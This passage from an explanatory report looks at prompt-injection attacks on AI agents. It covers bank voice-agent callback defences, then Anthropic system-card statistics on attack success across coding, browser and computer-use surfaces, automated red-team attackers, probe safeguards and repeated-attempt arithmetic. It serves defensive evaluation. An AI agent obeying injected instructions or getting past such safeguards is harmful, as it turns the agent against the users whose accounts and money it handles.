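Forging a caller's number changes the number the recipient sees, but it does not redirect calls made to that number. A bank that hangs up and calls the number in its records will normally reach the customer instead of the impostor.

The number for a return call has to come from a source the attacker does not control. ATHR's victims reached the criminals by calling the number in the email. They should have used the number on their bank card or the company's official website. For a voice agent, the harness should take the number from the customer's record, so that neither the caller nor the model can choose it. This also prevents a caller from directing the return call to a premium-rate number.

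Calling a customer back fails if a thief has taken over the customer's number or recently persuaded the bank to change the number on file. The bank should therefore require another form of confirmation for some time after a number changes.

A bank can also ask the customer to approve a transaction in its app. The voice agent prepares the transfer, and the bank's software shows the amount and recipient in the app and waits for approval. Unlike a code, this approval can't be read out over the telephone. An ATHR-style caller could still persuade the customer to approve the transfer, but a customer who sees that they are about to send $2,000 to a stranger may realise that something is wrong.

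The customer must have registered the second channel before the call, or the confirmation may go to the attacker, as Meta's reset links did. Some genuine customers will call because they have lost the phone with the app on it. The bank needs another way to help them, such as a visit to a branch, and its voice agent should not be able to waive that requirement because the caller is in a hurry.

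## One model measured on several surfaces

The experiments in the earlier cases used different models, so a gap between two results could come from the model, the surface or how the researchers counted. Testing one model on several surfaces rules out the model as a cause. Anthropic published such a test in May 2026 in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a document released with the model to describe its abilities, risks and safety tests. The card covers indirect prompt injection on four surfaces: tool use, coding, web browsing and computer use (where the agent looks at a desktop and operates its mouse and keyboard).

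VentureBeat reported that attackers succeeded in 7.03% of attempts in coding and 31.5% in the browser, and that safeguards cut the browser figure to 0.5%. These figures match the card. But the coding and browser tests used different attackers, so the results don't show that a browser is four times as dangerous as a code editor.

### What each figure counts

The table shows the results for three surfaces with "thinking" on, meaning the model writes out its reasoning before it acts. The safeguards are mainly probes, small detectors that check the model's internal activity for signs of an injection.

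| Surface | Scenarios and attempts at each | Successful attempts | With safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40, with 200 attempts | 7.03% | 2.09% | 57.5% | 37.5% |
| Computer use | 14, with 200 attempts | 7.14% | 5.11% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Browser | 129, with 10 attempts | 31.5% | 0.5% | 62.8% | 3.9% |

The attacker in the coding test was Shade, an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan. Like the attacker OpenAI trained for Atlas, it improves through reinforcement learning. The standard version found no successful attacks on Anthropic's latest models, so Gray Swan trained a stronger one against older Claude models. The stronger version practised on the same 40 scenarios that Anthropic later used in the test, which gave it a large advantage.

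Shade also attacked the computer-use agent, but in only 14 scenarios, so each one changes the share broken by about seven percentage points. Seven broken scenarios out of 14 would be compatible with a true share from 23% to 77%. Anthropic traces the increase with safeguards in the last column to a single scenario, which went from no successes in 200 attempts to one.

Professional red-teamers, who are hired to test systems by attacking them, developed the browser attacks against the previous model, Opus 4.7. Anthropic then used those attacks on Opus 4.8. VentureBeat describes an attacker "that adapted in real time", which is true of the work on Opus 4.7 but not of the 31.5% result on Opus 4.8. Attacks written for Opus 4.8 might have succeeded more often, so the fall from 40.0% on Opus 4.7 to 31.5% on Opus 4.8 is weak evidence that the newer model is safer.

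The 0.5% corresponds to about six successful attempts, in five of the 129 scenarios. Anthropic does not report that the red-teamers could revise their attacks after seeing how the safeguards responded. The figure therefore measures how well the safeguards stop attacks developed on an earlier model, which is easier than stopping attacks designed to get past them.

For tool use, Gray Swan ran a fixed set of attacks in 19 scenarios. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts was 9.6%. Anthropic considers this benchmark too easy for current models, because red-teamers wrote the attacks for older ones.

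Turning off thinking raised the attacker's success rate from 7.03% to 17.44% in coding but lowered it from 31.5% to 17.8% in the browser. Anthropic does not explain why. A developer who changes this setting could make an agent safer on one surface and more vulnerable on another.

### Why the surface makes a difference

The form of the input is one likely reason. A coding agent mostly reads text, while a computer-use agent reads screenshots, where a planted instruction can look like a button or a system message. Developers may also have less experience training models to resist attacks in images.

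The number of available actions matters too. Anthropic points out that a browser agent can open URLs, fill in forms, click buttons and download files, and an attacker who influences the agent can exploit any of these actions. A longer task also exposes the agent to more material from strangers. Attackers get different amounts of feedback as well, and someone who can watch an agent's replies and try again will find a working attack sooner than someone who plants a comment and never learns what happened.

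The Opus 4.8 results can't separate these causes, because the scenarios and attackers changed along with the surface. A later benchmark from Gray Swan allows a fairer comparison because it collects attacks the same way for several surfaces. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, reports a 4.1% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts for computer use, 0.3% for coding and zero for tool use.

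Other Claude models show the same weakness in graphical interfaces. An earlier VentureBeat article reports that Opus 4.6 resisted every coding attack in 200 attempts. Without safeguards, attacks through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time with 200 attempts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that most of Claude Haiku 5.5's remaining vulnerability on Gray Swan's benchmark was also in graphical computer use.

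### Later Claude models

The next table gives the share of attempts that succeeded with thinking on, from Anthropic's system cards for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. The first three rows exclude safeguards designed to counter prompt injection. Auto mode adds a second model that can block a dangerous tool call after the probes have checked the incoming text.

| Surface | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
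| Coding | 7.03% | 0.56% | 9.26% |
| Computer use | 7.14% | 0.54% | 0.07% |
| Browser | 31.5% | 3.70% | 2.64% |
| Browser in auto mode | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |

Opus 5 did much better than Opus 4.8 in every row. Fable 5.1's 9.26% in the coding test mostly reflects Opus 4.8's answers, so it is not a fair comparison with Opus 5. When one of Anthropic's classifiers detects a possible cyberattack, it can pass the request to Opus 4.8, which answered 95% of the coding requests that received a valid response. Anthropic found no successful attack among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

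The product works this way, so users would face the same risk. A safeguard against user misuse had replaced a model that resists injection well with a less resistant one. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

In the browser test, 21 of the 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1 also came through a substitute model. No attacks succeeded in auto mode. The test had 110 scenarios by then, so even if no attack succeeds, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could be as high as about 2.7%. This estimate applies only to attacks like those in the test.

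Anthropic also corrected some figures because Gray Swan had labelled certain runs "without thinking" when the models were thinking. The Opus 5 card gave a computer-use rate of 0.39% without thinking, and the corrected rate in the later card is 3.57%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 resisted injection about as well as Opus 5 or better on every test. But it refused malicious requests from its users less often than any other model in the comparison. A buyer therefore can't infer how well a model resists injected instructions from how often it refuses users' harmful requests, or the reverse.

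Haiku 5.5, a smaller and cheaper model from October 2026, largely matched Anthropic's best models in resisting adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, according to Help Net Security. It was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark.

### What a stronger attacker did to the same score

A low attack success rate can mean that the model resists attacks well or that the attacker is weak. Anthropic's coding tests of Opus 5 show how much the rate depends on the attacker.

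| Test of Opus 5 in coding, with thinking | Successful attempts | With probes | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shade, in the Opus 5 card | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 |
| Shade, in the Fable 5.1 card | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 of 40 |
| Stronger version of Shade | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

The difference between the first two rows probably comes from the substitute model, Opus 4.8, which answered 57% of the requests in the second test. Sonnet 5 never used a substitute, and its score hardly changed between the two cards.

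For the third row, Gray Swan trained Shade for longer and on a wider variety of attacks. The share of attempts that the same model resisted fell from more than 97% to about 9%. Probes still blocked most of the attacks, but at least one got past them in every scenario.

Anthropic regards this as a stress test, not a forecast, because Shade had again practised on the test scenarios. A real attacker usually doesn't know the victim's exact set-up and risks detection with every attempt. The objection to the 90.93% figure is reasonable, but it also means that a customer should expect neither that rate nor 0.56%.

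Researchers had already seen this pattern with published defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), mentioned earlier, Nasr and colleagues got past all twelve defences they tried. The title refers to the order of events, in which a developer tests a finished defence on existing attacks and the attacker then designs a new attack against that defence. The six detectors in Maloyan and Namiot's review had failed in the same way.

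Anthropic cites the study as a reason not to rely on fixed benchmarks, and its own browser tests support this. An automated attacker that combined known techniques had a 1.4% success rate against Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. Opus 4.8 later brought the rate on the automated browser test close to zero. When human experts supplied new attacks, the rate without safeguards was 31.5%.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

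Risks much smaller than Opera Neon's 10% rate also add up over repeated attempts, as the same formula shows. If attempts are independent and each has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. It passes 50% after 139 attempts and 90% after 460.

The formula fits Anthropic's results badly, however, because the attempts were not independent.

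| Test, without safeguards | Success per attempt | Attempts | Scenarios broken, if independent | Scenarios broken, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 57.5% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 10 | 98% | 62.8% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |

The last row shows most clearly how an average can hide differences between scenarios. Anthropic made 2,800 attempts on Opus 5, and about 15 succeeded, an average of 0.54%. All the successes were in one of the 14 scenarios, where the model was fairly vulnerable, with around 7.5% of attempts succeeding. It resisted all 2,600 attempts in the other scenarios.

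Suppose one set-up in 20 has a 10% chance of failing at each attempt and the other 19 never fail, so the average is 0.5% per attempt. An attacker who makes 200 attempts on a set-up chosen at random has about a 5% chance of succeeding, because success is almost certain if that set-up is the vulnerable one. If every set-up had the same 0.5% risk, the attacker's chance would be 63%.

A thousand attempts with an average success rate of 0.5% will produce five successes on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. If they are dependent, the successes can cluster, so an attacker might hijack nobody with one email and dozens of people with the next. This is a particular danger when many customers use the same model and harness, because an attack that works on one customer will often work on others.

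Two other kinds of dependence between attempts affect the total. The 63% could be too low if the attacker learns from each failure, because later attempts are then more likely to succeed. It could be too high if early attempts alert the vendor or the victim, who can then block the rest of the 200.

A company therefore needs both measures. It can use the share of successful attempts to help estimate how many incidents to expect across many users, and the share of broken scenarios to see how many different tasks have a weakness that a patient attacker could find.

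### What other developers publish

In June 2026, VentureBeat compared what four developers had published about prompt injection and found no two measurements alike.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 against known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. It reported a robustness score of 0.963, where higher is better, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking. If the score is the share of attacks the model resisted, the failure rate was 3.7%, up from 0.2%. The 3.7% can't be compared with Anthropic's 31.5%, because the surface, attacks and number of attempts all differ.

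Google said Gemini 3 was more resistant to prompt injection but gave no figure. Meta published results for LlamaFirewall, a set of protective tools that developers can put around a model. LlamaFirewall reduced the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75% on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues used for CaMeL. Those figures measure the tools on a public set of tasks, not a product that people use.

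None of the tests in VentureBeat's comparison covered voice. The figures for simulated telephone callers come from outside researchers, such as the *Aegis* team and Meyer and colleagues, who used their own scenarios and scoring. A company choosing a model for its call centre can't rely on browser or coding rates instead, because those tests don't include callers who can argue with the agent or commands hidden in audio.

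Gray Swan's benchmark allows a comparison between developers. In the version that Anthropic published with Opus 5, the chance that at least one of 15 attack attempts would succeed was 2.0% for Opus 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In a later version with more scenarios and attacks, Opus 5 scored 4.8%, and the best model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 9.2%. The rate for Opus 5 more than doubled without a new release of the model, so small differences between versions of the benchmark mean little.

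### Developers testing their own models

Anthropic sells the models it tests and decides which scenarios to use, which safeguards to turn on and which results to publish. Its browser test is internal, so outsiders can't repeat it.

A company interested only in advertising would still not choose to publish these results. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 was easier to attack than Opus 4.7 in coding, corrected its partner's mistake and published the 90.93% figure. VentureBeat makes a similar point about the 31.5% figure, which looks bad mainly because other developers gave no comparable number.

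Outside involvement helps, but much of it is not fully independent. Gray Swan developed its benchmark with Anthropic, other model developers, and government AI bodies in Britain and the United States. Anthropic says in the Opus 5 card that it selected the attacks itself, while in the Fable 5.1 card it says Gray Swan selected them. The attacks came from public competitions, and Anthropic excludes models that participants had attacked directly, because those models tend to score worse. This makes the comparison fairer, but it means the included models are tested only against attacks developed on other models.

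For Opus 4.8, Anthropic and Gray Swan also held a one-week bug bounty, in which experts competed for prizes by attacking several developers' models without knowing which was which. It covered 12 scenarios in tool use, coding and browsing. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 did better than comparable models from other developers, and that its own models ran without the extra protections it uses in products. The contest was closer to a real attack than a fixed benchmark is, because participants could adapt their attacks to what the model did. However, each person could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model, so the success rate partly measures how many failed attempts people made before one worked.

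Security vendors provide another check, but they benefit from high attack success rates because they sell protection, whereas model developers benefit from low ones. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* is a benchmark of long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor says the benchmark's attacks succeed against leading models from every provider.

Zenity's attacks on Claude in Chrome are harder to dismiss because they worked on a product that people were using. Zenity gave no success rates, so the average rate could be low, but the account takeovers show how much harm even a rare success can do.

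According to VentureBeat, the 0.5% figure applies to Anthropic's own browser products, and developers who use the model through its API do not get the same protections. A company that builds its own browser agent on Opus 4.8 would start closer to the 31.5% figure and have to add and test its own defences.
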